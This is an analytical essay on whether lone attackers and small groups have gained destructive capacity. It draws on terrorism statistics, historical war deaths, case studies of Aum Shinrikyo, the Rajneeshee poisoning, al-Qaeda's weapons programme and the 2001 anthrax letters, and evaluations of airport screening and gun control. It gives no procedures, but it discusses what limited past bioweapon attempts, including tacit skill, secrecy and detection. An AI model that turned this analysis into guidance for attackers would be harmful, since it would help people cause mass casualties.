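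Changes in war and government explain these movements much better. Iraq's toll was high during the insurgency and the rise of Islamic State, and fell after Islamic State's defeat. Afghanistan's fell once the Taliban, previously the main insurgents, became the government. Attacks have also moved towards borders, where states tend to have the least control. The share of attacks more than 100 kilometres from any border fell from 38% in 2011 to 23% in 2025. In the Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026), the institute's founder, Steve Killelea, likewise argues that terrorist groups quickly exploit the gap left when a state fragments.

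The deadliest attackers did not need new weapons either. In three of the twenty deadliest attacks of 2025, all in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the attackers used machetes or other blades and killed 158 people in total. Colombia provides a small test of a newer weapon, the explosive-carrying drone. The 2026 Index lists 77 attacks there with these drones in 2024 and 2025, with 10 deaths. That count must be too low, because the same publication describes a drone attack on a police helicopter in August 2025 that killed 13 officers. Adding those deaths gives about 0.3 per drone attack, still below Colombia's average of about 0.5 for all terrorist attacks in 2025. Drones may have other advantages for an attacker, such as safety, and people are still learning to use them.

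Comparing Iraq, the Sahel and Colombia reveals the effect of war and weak government but not the effect of technology, because all three had access to roughly the same technology at the same time. Rifles and explosives may well make a collapsed state far deadlier than it would have been in 1800. To measure that, researchers would need to compare similar states at different technological levels, and no terrorism data series goes back far enough.

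### Tabarrok's argument from six centuries

Records of war deaths go back far enough to look for a long-run trend. Tabarrok's main evidence is a chart of war deaths per head of world population from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies a great deal from year to year but has almost no long-run trend. He asks why it should be about the same in 1640, when soldiers fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and bombers. Technology improved fairly steadily while the death rate rose and fell in cycles, so he doubts that technology explains much of the variation.

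Tabarrok's second case is cybersecurity. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, and anyone with a phone now has more computing power than IBM had then. Hackers have still not brought down the internet, and no major country has gained a decisive advantage, though someone told in advance how cheap computing would become might have predicted chaos. The US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, which Tabarrok considers roughly in line with the growth of the economy and the rising share of it that is online.

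The third case is biology. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, and many other techniques have improved too, but he sees no noticeable change in the number of biological attacks or the damage they do.

Tabarrok's explanation, which he calls underdeveloped, is that attackers are also defenders. An invading army has to hold what it conquers, and hackers have to protect their own computers. If everyone needs both attack and defence, a technology that favours attack gives no side a lasting advantage. He accepts that AI could be different or that some threshold may lie ahead, but he thinks history puts the burden of proof on people who say so.

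### What the critics get right

The most basic objection is that deaths in war do not measure the offence-defence balance, which concerns how much each side must spend. Cullen O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, points out that the theory behind the term predicts more wars when attack is easy, but longer wars when defence is easy, as in the trenches of the First World War. Either can kill many people, so the death rate could stay flat even if the balance shifted greatly. Ben Stewart, replying to Tabarrok, gives examples of such shifts, including castles, which favoured defenders until cannon could break their walls.

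The cybersecurity case has a similar weakness. Tabarrok has no figure for attackers' spending, which matters if defenders have to spend 4% more each year to keep losses steady. The public also knows little about governments' offensive hacking, according to another reply. The losses from cybercrime are just as uncertain, as the estimates from Anterola and colleagues showed. Still, four decades without a collapse are decent evidence that defenders can adapt to cheaper computing if they pay to do so.

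A more serious problem is that Tabarrok's explanation does not fit lone attackers. The computer scientist Wei Dai objects that a person who wants to destroy the world with a biological weapon is not also a defender. The same is true of most terrorists, on a smaller scale. The New Orleans truck attacker, for example, had no territory or population to defend. David Manheim argues in another reply that if past stability came from attackers needing defences of their own, the history is a reason to worry more about weapons whose users need none.

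The destructive capacity of states and that of individuals can also move in opposite directions. Marcel D, a commenter, argues that the number of people a lone killer could shoot in a given time has obviously soared, whatever happened between armies. The shooting records only partly support him. Tabarrok's chart cannot settle the question, because wars kill so many people that even a hundredfold increase in deaths from lone attackers would barely change its line.

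The writer Gwern raises a different difficulty, about weapons that exist or could exist but that nobody has wanted to use. Nuclear powers could build bombs far more destructive than any in their arsenals, but they have had little reason to, since their own people live on the same planet. The record of war deaths would not show that they have this ability. Gwern adds that perhaps fewer than ten governments have ever been in a position to decide, so their restraint is weak evidence of what a much larger number of people would do. This is the luck-or-motive claim applied to states, and it also weakens the biological case. Cheap sequencing may have had no effect on attacks because very few people with the skills wanted to attack anyone.

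### Have the worst wars become deadlier?

O'Keefe finds a trend that Tabarrok overlooked in the same chart. Before 1600, no conflict in the data killed more than 100 people per 100,000 of world population, but afterwards this happened several times per century. The Thirty Years' War, which ended in 1648, was unmatched for about 300 years, until the two world wars. Conflicts that killed more than 20 per 100,000 also became steadily more common. O'Keefe thinks a long-run increase in the destructive power of weapons would produce this pattern, even after allowing for better defences. The highest death tolls matter more than the average to someone worried about catastrophe.

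A commenter suggested that wars had come to involve more of the world, rather than becoming deadlier for the countries that fought them, which O'Keefe called a good point. The English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the population, by the commenter's figure, but hardly affected the world rate because it involved one small country. The world wars involved much of the planet at once. This reading would weaken the inference about weapons, but technology would still be part of the explanation, since steamships, railways and radio helped governments fight across continents. The period before 1600 is also only half as long as the period after it, so it had fewer chances to include an extreme war, and historians know less about its death tolls.

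O'Keefe, discussing whether AI could defeat humanity, notes that an attacker may need only a temporary advantage. This point also applies to small groups. A society that restores the balance after ten years has done well by Tabarrok's measure, even though people died in the meantime. Because the measure is a long-run average, it hides how long the society took to adapt, and the claim about defence depends on that delay.

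### Which of the three claims fits best?

The death totals offer little support for the claim that individual destructive capacity hasn't grown, because they don't measure how much harm one person can do. But they are evidence against a simple version of the opposite view, that more powerful tools in more hands automatically mean more deaths.

The records of terrorism and war fit the defence claim better, provided that "defence" includes courts, elections, unions and a government that controls its territory, as well as police and scanners. The same explosives and guns are far deadlier where the state has collapsed, as in Russia in 1906, Barcelona in 1920 and the Sahel today. Low harm in places with weak defences would have counted against the claim, but harm in those places did not stay low.

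But motive explains much of the same pattern. According to the 2026 Index, attacks kill 2.2 people on average in conflict countries and 0.9 elsewhere. That difference is far too small to explain why conflict countries have 98% of the deaths. By a rough calculation, they must also have about twenty times as many attacks as all other countries combined. Some of that gap comes from police stopping plots in peaceful countries, but war also gives many more people a reason to kill, and we can't separate the two effects using data that leave out foiled plots. The shares of plots that the authorities foil are better evidence.

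The record of the conflict zones is also hard to reconcile with the defence claim. Armed groups there have had territory, money, years of relative freedom and a clear willingness to kill civilians, yet they have killed mostly with rifles, bombs and blades. Controls elsewhere may have kept the most dangerous materials out of their reach. If not, something other than local defences prevented a catastrophe, most likely a lack of skill or a lack of interest in weapons made from such materials.

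## Why did the most ambitious attackers fall short?

A few attackers have wanted to do more than they could with rifles and bombs, and some of them had money, scientists or a laboratory. Investigators have documented four such cases well: the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the 1990s, a religious commune in Oregon in 1984, al-Qaeda's weapons programme in Afghanistan, and the anthrax letters of 2001. The commune and the al-Qaeda programme killed nobody. The anthrax letters and Aum's two attacks with the nerve agent sarin killed 27 people in total, fewer than the Tsuyama gunman killed in one night in 1938.

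### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse that his followers could prevent, then one that only they would survive, and finally one that they should bring about. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, traces the last change to Japan's 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won very few votes.

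By 1995 Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) estimated that the group had 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide and more than $1 billion in assets, and reported that it actively recruited scientists in Japan and Russia. But only about a dozen people close to its leader, Shoko Asahara, carried out the attacks. Ordinary members helped staff the weapons facilities, often without knowing what they were for.

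*Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study led by the former US navy secretary Richard Danzig, gives the fullest account of the weapons work. His team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. The Japanese authorities had never questioned them in much detail about biological weapons, because only the chemical weapons had hurt people. Nobody can repeat all of those interviews, because Japan executed Asahara and 12 of his followers in 2018 (ABC News, *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*).

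The interviews revealed a long series of biological attacks that had no effect. In 1990 the cult targeted the parliament, the Imperial Palace, an airport, two American naval bases and a rival religious group. Nobody fell ill, and the police did not notice. It failed again in 1993. The cult had more success with sarin, which killed 8 people and injured 140 in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, according to the Japanese Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*. Its attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 14 and injured more than 6,000, according to the latest count in Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary*.

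Danzig mainly attributes the biological failures to a lack of practical skill. The man in charge had trained in virology and had little experience with bacteria. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) adds that leaders exaggerated their projects' progress to please Asahara. Bleek thinks that if the group had overcome any one of its problems, another would still have stopped it.

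The cult was also badly suited to scientific work. Its members took an interest in plasma guns and earthquake machines, and bought land in Australia hoping to find uranium. In *Aum Shinrikyo’s Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) blame the cult's failures on unchecked fantasy, self-imposed ideological constraints and capricious leadership. Rosenau (2001) argues in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that a paranoid and sometimes violent group is a poor setting for sound scientific judgement.

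The police handled the cult badly, but it feared them so much that they disrupted its weapons work almost by accident. Members of the cult had been murdering people since 1989. When neighbours complained in 1993 about a foul smell from one of its buildings, officers collected samples that nobody tested until after the subway attack. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that no American agency had regarded the cult as dangerous before that attack. But when police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in autumn 1990, the cult took this as the start of a raid, dismantled its weapons facilities and did not revive the biological work until 1992. In January 1995 a newspaper reported traces of sarin near the cult's compound, and the cult destroyed much of its stock. Two months later it hurriedly made the sarin for the subway attack, hoping to prevent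 a raid.

### The commune in Oregon

The Rajneeshees, followers of an Indian guru, had a commune of several thousand people in rural Oregon and wanted control of the county government. In 1984 some of their leaders planned to make other voters too ill to go to the polls. As a trial that September, they contaminated food in restaurants in the town of The Dalles. Thomas Török and colleagues investigated the outbreak for the public health authorities and counted 751 people ill. Of these, 45 went to hospital and none died.

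The commune was rich enough to keep dozens of Rolls-Royces for its guru, but the poisoning cost little. It took about a dozen people, including a nurse who ran the commune's medical services. This is the only one of the four cases in which the weapon did roughly what the attackers wanted. They aimed to keep people in bed on election day rather than kill them, so they chose an illness that is seldom fatal. They never carried out the larger attack, and they did not win control of the county.

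Health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. They learned the truth about a year later, after the commune's leaders fell out and the guru publicly accused his former secretary of the poisoning.

### Al-Qaeda's programme

Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaeda's leader, wrote in a 1999 memo that the group had noticed chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. A Wall Street Journal reporter found the memo on a computer in Kabul, along with plans for a start-up budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Asahara, after his own failures, came to suspect that the American warnings were meant to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

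*A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* (Leitenberg, 2018) describes the al-Qaeda programme that followed as mildly serious but poorly carried out. The group paid a Pakistani microbiologist with a doctorate to obtain what it needed in Europe, but he failed. It gave the biological work to a Malaysian with a bachelor's degree who had been a medical technician in the army. Leitenberg considers him unqualified and says he achieved nothing. Two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists also offered their services but apparently gave no useful help with biology. The chemical work got as far as killing caged animals. The American-led invasion of late 2001 ended the programme after about two years.

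A presidential commission on American intelligence was less dismissive in 2005. It called the biological programme extensive and well organised, and said it was further along than American agencies had believed before the invasion. Neither the commission nor Leitenberg describes a finished weapon. Leitenberg worked partly from declassified documents, whereas the commission had access to secret ones, so an outsider can't easily decide between their accounts.

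### The anthrax letters

The anthrax letters are the main evidence that biological weapons may be within an individual's reach. In September and October 2001 someone posted anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. One FBI document put the total damage at more than $1 billion, which would meet the damage threshold in California's and New York's AI laws despite the small death toll.

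The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who had worked for decades at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, was solely responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters. If so, he needed no budget or recruits, because he already had the training, a legitimate reason to handle the material and a government-funded laboratory. Prosecutors suggested that he wanted to revive support for a vaccine programme he had worked on. He killed himself in 2008 before they could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

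Some of his colleagues and several members of Congress rejected the conclusion. The FBI had also spent years pursuing a different scientist, whom the government later cleared and compensated. In 2011 a National Research Council committee reviewed the investigation's science and found that it could not, alone, establish where the anthrax came from. It also found no scientific basis for estimating how much skill the attacker needed.

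The argument that the 2001 anthrax letters required an expert rests largely on who the FBI thinks sent them. If the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, one trained insider did what Aum Shinrikyo, a cult with a billion dollars, could not, which suggests that skill and access matter more than the size of the group. If the FBI was wrong, the inference is weaker but probably still holds, because most of the alternatives critics have proposed involve other laboratories or a state.

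The death toll is a poor guide to what the sender could have done. The letters announced the danger, and the first ones told recipients to take penicillin, which suggests the sender wasn't trying to kill as many people as possible. Leitenberg, who accepts the FBI's account, complains that few analysts include the case when they discuss terrorists and biological weapons. Omitting it makes lack of skill look like a more complete barrier than it was.

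### What limited the deaths?

The table gives a rough judgement for each case. Aum appears twice because its biological and chemical work ended so differently.

| Attempt | Deaths | Skill | Organisation | Detection | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum, biological | 0 | Main limit | Made it worse | Fear of police caused delays | No |
| Aum, sarin | 22 | Partly | Partly | Forced a hurried attack | No |
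| Rajneeshees | 0 | No | No | No, discovered a year later | Main limit |
| Al-Qaeda | 0 | Main limit | Hired the wrong people | Invasion ended it | No |
| Anthrax letters (FBI's account) | 5 | No | No, one person | No, identified years later | Probably |

The two groups that wanted to kill on a large scale lacked the skill to do it with biology, and the attackers who had enough skill for their purpose don't seem to have wanted mass death. This pattern fits both the luck-or-motive claim and the view that very few people have the capacity in the first place. Detection played a smaller part than the defence claim requires. The authorities did not identify the biological work and stop it before an attack in any of the four cases, unless the invasion of Afghanistan counts.

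But public histories cover these cases at length because the attackers made progress or were famous. If we also counted plots that police stopped early, detection would explain a larger share of the failures.

### Why money did not buy skill

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people gain by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. Someone can read everything about baking and still not know when dough feels right. Laboratory work requires many such judgements, and scientists usually learn them by working beside someone who can already make them. Leitenberg mentions a postdoctoral researcher in Japan who had good equipment and supportive colleagues but failed for six months at a procedure that other scientists had published. His laboratory had to send him to Paris for training.

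A lack of formal education has not been the main obstacle for attackers. In *Engineers of Jihad*, Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that engineering was by far the most popular subject among violent extremists who had been to university. Aum had a virologist and a medical doctor but lacked people who had done this particular kind of work before, and a degree in a related field was a weak substitute for that experience.

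Terrorism researchers have made the same distinction for ordinary weapons. *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, by Broekaert and Clarke, cites Brian Jackson, who argues that written instructions are not enough without tacit knowledge, and Michael Kenney, who considers practical experience far more valuable than abstract technical knowledge. Broekaert and Clarke give the example of Islamic State, which became very good at building vehicle bombs in Iraq and Syria through trial and error. Towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017 the bombs got worse, mainly because so many of the engineers had died and manuals could not replace their skill.

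Islamic State is also the best test of what happens when a group has almost everything except skill. It had a substantial income and controlled Mosul, a large city where its people could work without police interference. In 2015 it became the first non-state group to synthesise a chemical warfare agent since Aum, about 22 years earlier. Leitenberg judges the product poor and the quantity small, and thinks a single French national probably did the work. A private count listed 76 alleged chemical attacks by the group in Iraq and Syria up to October 2017. International inspectors verified only a handful of those said to involve the new agent. Leitenberg found no reported deaths, though Iraqi officials said a small girl died after an attack on the town of Taza in 2016.

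This partly explains why groups in conflict zones that held territory and were clearly willing to kill civilians have caused no catastrophe. Local policing can't be the reason, because there was almost none in Mosul under Islamic State. But the group was at war with several armies and had only a few years. It seems that money and territory help but don't produce skilled people quickly.

How long this barrier lasts depends on whether novices have to learn the skill from other people. Some of it may be easier to write down than experts think, and an AI system that could watch and correct a novice might teach more of it than a textbook can.

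### Secrecy makes it harder to recruit and supervise

An ordinary research director with Aum's problem would have hired a bacteriologist, but a secret organisation that tries this risks the bacteriologist saying no and going to the police.

The political scientist Jacob Shapiro studies this problem in *The terrorist's dilemma* using agency theory, the branch of economics about relying on people whose aims differ from one's own and whose work is hard to watch. He argues that terrorist groups have the problem even when everyone believes in the cause, because members disagree about how much violence to use and against whom, and some waste or steal money.

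A company keeps its staff in line by asking for accounts, inspecting their work and dismissing people. A covert group can do the same, but police can find every report, meeting and payment record, and a dismissed member may talk. Supervising members closely therefore makes the group more efficient but easier to detect. Leaders can reduce that risk by leaving members alone, but an unsupervised cell may overspend or attack the wrong target.

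Zawahiri took the second course, at least with expenses. In another message from the computers in Kabul, he scolded a member in Yemen for sloppy accounts and demanded an explanation for a telephone bill. The rebuke may have saved al-Qaeda a few hundred dollars, but it also created a written record that later appeared in an American newspaper.

Each additional person in a plot is another chance of exposure. If every participant had a 2% chance per year of giving the plot away, whether by talking, defecting or getting arrested for something else, one person would have about a 90% chance of keeping the secret for five years. Twelve people would have about a 30% chance, and a hundred would have about one chance in 24,000. The 2% is invented, and real leaks are not independent of one another, but the chance of staying hidden falls very quickly as a project grows.

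These cases add to Kelly's argument in *Myth of the Lone Villain* that large projects will fail because the people they need will refuse to help. Here, people mostly agreed to help and caused trouble later. The Rajneeshees kept their secret during a health investigation, but it came out when they quarrelled. Aum kept its secret by trusting only a small inner circle, whose members did everything from planning attacks to driving the trucks. But the people best placed to tell Asahara that his biological programme was failing also wanted his favour, and he had no outside expert to ask. Secrecy was part of the reason the cult never acquired the skill it needed, so lack of skill and bad organisation aren't separate explanations.

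The trade-off has limits as an explanation. A leak does not stop a group if nobody acts on it, as when the samples in Tokyo went untested. A group that governs a city has less need to hide. The trade-off disappears for one person who already has the skill, which is why the anthrax letters are worrying despite their low death toll. Anything that lets one person do the work of twelve would weaken the protection that society now gets from the difficulty of keeping a group's work secret.

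### Why most attackers choose simple tools

Most terrorists never attempt attacks this ambitious. With her theory of lethal empowerment, Cronin tries to explain which technologies they do adopt. She finds that they favour technologies that are accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to carry and conceal, and on sale to anyone. These also tend to be mature, effective, useful for several purposes and easy to adapt. New technologies spread in clusters, in which one makes another more useful. The New Orleans truck attacker, for example, had used smart glasses to scout the area and got his truck through a peer-to-peer rental service.

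The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman came to a similar list from research on what makes ordinary crimes easy or attractive. The initials of their nine criteria for weapons spell MURDEROUS: multi-purpose, undetectable, removable, destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe. "Removable" means that the attacker can carry the weapon away, and "safe" means safe for the attacker.

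A rifle in the United States meets most of these criteria, while a biological weapon meets very few. A biological weapon may be destructive and hard to detect, but it is also unreliable, complicated and dangerous to whoever makes it. An attacker who only wants to kill dozens has no reason to spend years developing one. The gunman who killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016 had no training from any terrorist group, yet he killed almost ten times as many people as the anthrax letters did.

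Nobody has tested either framework empirically, however. Both lists describe weapons that terrorists are already known to use, so those weapons naturally score well. Neither list weights its criteria, so when one weapon is more destructive but less simple than another, the lists do not predict which one an attacker will choose. A real test would score new technologies before anyone had misused them, then see which ones terrorists adopted.

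The frameworks also describe typical attackers, but catastrophe depends on unusual ones, such as a group that wants the world to end and will not be satisfied with rifles. Aum kept returning to biological weapons for years, although these weapons failed on nearly every criterion, and Danzig found this persistence striking.

A technology's scores also change over time. Broekaert and Clarke describe adoption in four phases: flawed early experiments, gradual improvement, a breakthrough, and finally a contest with the security services. Some of the improvement comes from manufacturers who have nothing to do with terrorism. Small drones were once expensive and unreliable, and Islamic State could use them in the 2010s partly because companies had made them cheap and easy to fly for ordinary customers. Attackers' preference for simple tools therefore protects people from a dangerous technology only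 while it remains complicated.

### What can a handful of failures prove?

People have drawn opposite lessons from Aum. Issues in Science and Technology contrasts those who think the cult showed how easily a non-state group could develop biological weapons with Leitenberg, who thinks it showed how hard it is and places al-Qaeda far behind Aum. In 2018, Leitenberg rated the threat from terrorists with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as very low. Bleek takes a middle position. He thinks success is harder than popular accounts suggest, but that Aum failed as much because of its own mistakes as because the task was difficult, and that a later group might make fewer mistakes.

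The number of failures tells us very little, because only Aum and al-Qaeda clearly set out to kill on a large scale with biological weapons. Even if each project had a 50% chance of success, both would fail a quarter of the time. How they failed is more informative, because near misses would suggest that luck played a part. By Bleek's account, Aum's biological programme did not come close to succeeding, because it faced several obstacles and probably overcame none. Its sarin attacks were closer to a near miss. The cult had a working weapon and used it in crowded trains, and its haste may have saved many lives.

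Reporting also distorts the record, and not always in the same direction. An attack that has no effect may go unnoticed, unlike one that kills people. In October 1995, seven months after the subway attack, the Senate staff knew of perhaps one failed biological attack by Aum. The interviews later revealed many more. If the cult had given up before it turned to sarin, these failed attacks might have remained unknown. Other groups may have tried and given up in the same way. If so, attempts are more common than the record suggests, and each is less likely to succeed.

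The historical record can also omit successful attacks. People mistook the Oregon poisoning for an ordinary outbreak for a year, and might still do so if the commune's leaders had not fallen out. An attack that killed thousands would be harder to mistake for a natural event, but a small one could escape notice. Governments also keep some discoveries secret, and histories don't include programmes that are still under way.

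Other reports exaggerate the threat. Leitenberg complains that even professional journals credited Aum with a toxin it never managed to make, and that hundreds of papers cited accounts of al-Qaeda's caged animals as evidence of chemical weapons. About ten years before he wrote, two American officials told him privately that several terrorist groups were interested in biological weapons, but he had seen no sign of those groups since. He also notes that in Syria, Islamic State and the government both had reasons to inflate the number of chemical attacks by insurgents.

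Danzig compares the situation to Russian roulette, in which many chambers prove harmless "but some chambers are loaded" (quoted by CNAS, the think tank that published his study, 2011). The comparison is useful, but it understates the danger in one way. A revolver's chambers stay the same from one game to the next, while the share of groups capable of a successful attack can grow. Aum and al-Qaeda failed for much the same reason, a shortage of people with practical skill, so their failures are closer to one piece of evidence than two. They are also weak evidence of how a group without that shortage would fare.

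## How much did security institutions contribute?

The police did not stop Aum or the sender of the anthrax letters before they killed people, but attackers like these are rare. Security institutions spend most of their effort on hijackers, gunmen and bombers. There have been enough of their attacks that the effect of a particular measure should be easier to detect.

### Passenger screening and hijacking

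Researchers have studied hijacking more closely than any other target of security measures. In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) collected records of 1,101 attempts between 1931 and 2003. Until the mid-1960s there were never more than ten a year worldwide. The numbers then rose sharply, with 39 attempts on flights from American airports in 1969 and 64 on flights from other countries in 1970. Of the 826 attempts up to 1985 that they analysed in detail, only 123 were terrorist, while 272 involved diversions to Cuba.

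In January 1973 American airports installed metal detectors. In February the United States and Cuba agreed to return or prosecute hijackers, and American regulators required police officers at every passenger checkpoint. Only two hijackings began at American airports that year.

Dugan and colleagues estimated how quickly one attempt followed another before and after these changes, allowing for the hijackers' motives and the success of recent attempts. Their results imply that the chance of a new attempt on any given day fell by about 80% for flights from American airports and by 48% for other flights. A typical hijacker's chance of success when leaving an American airport also fell, from 30% to 5%.

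The economist William Landes had reached a similar answer in 1978 using a different method. He estimated that without compulsory screening, and with hijackers' chance of arrest unchanged from 1972, there would have been 41 to 67 hijackings between 1973 and 1976 in addition to the 11 that took place.

This pattern supports the defence claim, but it is harder to tell which measure was responsible, because all three began within about a month. Regulators had already ordered tighter screening in January 1972, and attempts on American flights did not fall. Attempts to reach Cuba had dropped by about a third after October 1970, when Cuba made hijacking a crime. That law required no equipment, since it worked by taking away the hijackers' refuge.

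Imitation may explain why the hijacking wave collapsed so fast. Holden, cited by Dugan and colleagues, found that each successful hijacking for ransom in the United States prompted two more attempts on average, typically within a couple of months. Preventing one success could therefore also prevent later attempts.

The study found no significant effect on terrorist hijackings alone, but it had too few cases to show that the detectors didn't deter terrorists. The best estimate is a fall of about 47%, but the true effect could be anything from a fall of 77% to a rise of 17%.

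### Did attackers move to other targets?

A security measure can prevent attacks at airports and still save no lives if attackers strike elsewhere. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, the economist Walter Enders compares terrorist groups to businesses and expects them to switch to a similar kind of attack if one kind becomes more expensive.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested this idea on quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They modelled several types of attack together, so that a change in one could affect the others. They found that hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell after airports installed metal detectors, but kidnappings, hostage sieges and assassinations rose. Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990), in *UN conventions, technology and retaliation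 in the fight against terrorism*, had already found the same shift towards other forms of hostage-taking, and no discernible effect from international agreements.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime policies, summarises a pooled analysis of five such studies. The analysis found that airport security reduced hijackings by about six in each period and increased other attacks by about seven, with no significant change overall.

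This result is strong evidence against the idea that screening reduced terrorism as a whole, but it has two weaknesses. The studies compare the years before and after a single date, so anything else that encouraged kidnapping after 1973 would look like displacement. They also count attacks rather than deaths. An attacker who shoots one diplomat instead of seizing an airliner with 200 passengers can kill far fewer people, so this kind of displacement would still reduce the risk of catastrophe.

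Airport screening greatly reduced the number of people who tried to hijack a plane, but it did much less to limit the worst case. The United States had no hijackings from 1992 to 1999 and one failed attempt in 2000. Then, on the morning of September 11, 2001, nineteen men hijacked four airliners. A hijacker willing to die could still do as much damage with an airliner as ever.

### A trillion dollars and seven studies

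Few other measures have been studied even this much. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found 354 that might contain an evaluation. On closer reading, about 80 seemed to contain one. Only ten were moderately rigorous, for example because they compared places or periods with and without a measure. Three of those dealt with medical questions, leaving seven.

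Even these seven studies are not all independent of one another. Four come from one group of co-authors, and five rely mainly on versions of the same chronology of attacks.

The results for measures other than airport screening were discouraging. Fortifying embassies did not appear to reduce attacks on them, and longer sentences for hijackers had no clear effect. Terrorist attacks increased in the short run after military retaliation by the United States and Israel. The review reports no results on informers, surveillance, explosives or guns. Its search ended in 2004 and could not include secret evaluations, so it may have missed useful work.

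*Dealing with Uncertainty* (van Um and Pisoiu, 2015) cites an estimate by the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer and risk specialist Mark Stewart that the United States allocated more than $1 trillion to fighting terrorism between 2001 and 2011. To evaluate a security measure, Mueller and Stewart multiply the chance of an attack without the measure by the losses the attack would cause and by the share of the risk that the measure removes, then compare the result with the measure's cost.

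Most of the extra spending looks wasteful by this method. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), Mueller and Stewart calculated that the increase in American domestic security spending would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than four attacks a day on the scale of the car bomb that failed in Times Square in 2010. They judged some measures more favorably. In earlier work on aviation, they estimated that reinforced cockpit doors cost about $800,000 per life saved, compared with $180 million for armed air marshals.

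The weak point in Mueller and Stewart's calculation is the chance of an attack without the security measure, which nobody can observe. The result also depends on the size of the attack. If one attack would cost $200 billion, preventing one every two years would justify spending $100 billion a year. A measure can also work well and still cost too much, so someone could accept all of their figures and still believe that security has kept deaths low.

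### Guns and explosives

Australia offers the best-known test of gun control. After a man shot 35 people dead at Port Arthur in 1996, its governments banned most semi-automatic rifles and bought back about 650,000 guns. In the 18 years through 1996, the country had 13 shootings that killed at least five people. At that rate, it would have had about 16 more over the next 22 years. It had none until 2018, when a man killed six members of his family.

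New Zealand is culturally similar to Australia and kept looser gun laws, yet it too had no such shooting for two decades after 1997. The researchers Samara McPhedran and Jeanine Baker used this comparison to question how much the Australian ban had achieved. In 2019, one gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, and the comparison began to favour the ban. Because a single attack could reverse the result, the comparison is fairly weak evidence either way.

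The Institute for Economics and Peace calls the Bondi Beach attack of December 2025 Australia's first mass-casualty shooting since Port Arthur, a description that leaves out the family killing. Two gunmen fired on a gathering of about 1,000 people and killed 15, fewer than half as many as the lone gunman killed at Port Arthur in 1996. Limits on the guns they could get may partly explain the lower toll, but a bystander also disarmed one of them. Gun control may have reduced both the number of attacks and the deaths in each, but it did not prevent two determined attackers from killing many people.

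The evidence is thinner for explosives. No individual or pair in a Western country has killed as many people with a bomb as the two men responsible for the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Controls on materials may be a good explanation in Europe, but the American government was slow to impose them. Congress ordered controls on sales of a key material in 2007, and the Department of Homeland Security proposed rules in 2011 but had not made them final ten years later. Sellers may instead have prevented some attacks by reporting suspicious customers.

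Attackers may also have turned away from bombs for reasons of their own. The institute notes that from about 2015 Islamic State encouraged its sympathisers to use vehicles and knives. Almost anyone can get these, and the state cannot realistically prevent it. Controls on explosives may have caused the shift, or Islamic State may have decided to ask less of its recruits.

### What foil rates leave out

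Another measure of police and intelligence work is the share of known plots that the authorities stop. The Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* reports that security services foiled 97% of plots involving a minor between 2022 and 2025, and 68% of those involving only adults. The institute's website, Vision of Humanity, calls the 68% a "success rate", which readers could easily mistake for the share of plotters who succeeded.

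Both percentages describe Islamic State plots, so they don't give a rate for Western terrorism in general. The 97% is 30 plots out of 31, a sample so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 83% to nearly 100%. The institute thinks minors get caught because they communicate carelessly, attract attention online and behave in ways that relatives and teachers notice. If so, families and schools deserve some of the credit for catching them, along with the security services.

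The institute also reports that lone actors are three times as likely as groups to carry out an attack. Its plot data on this point cover European jihadists from 1994 to 2021, among whom lone plotters have outnumbered groups since 2015. A higher rate for lone actors is not surprising, because they have no accomplices who might talk.

The size of the difference is more doubtful, because the data make lone actors look more effective than they are. When two people discuss an attack, they form a conspiracy that police can discover and prosecutors can charge, but someone who considers an attack alone and loses interest leaves no record. Lone plots therefore tend to enter the data only when they are close to succeeding.

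The same problem affects every foil rate. The usual calculation divides foiled plots by the total of foiled and launched plots. It counts some plots that would have come to nothing and misses others. The table sorts 200 invented plans by what would have happened.

| What happened to the plan | Number of plans | How the foil rate treats it |
|---|---|---|
| The attack went ahead | 32 | Launched |
| Police stopped a plot that would have gone ahead | 34 | Foiled |
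| Police stopped a plot that would have come to nothing | 34 | Foiled |
| The plotter gave up and nobody noticed | 100 | Missing |

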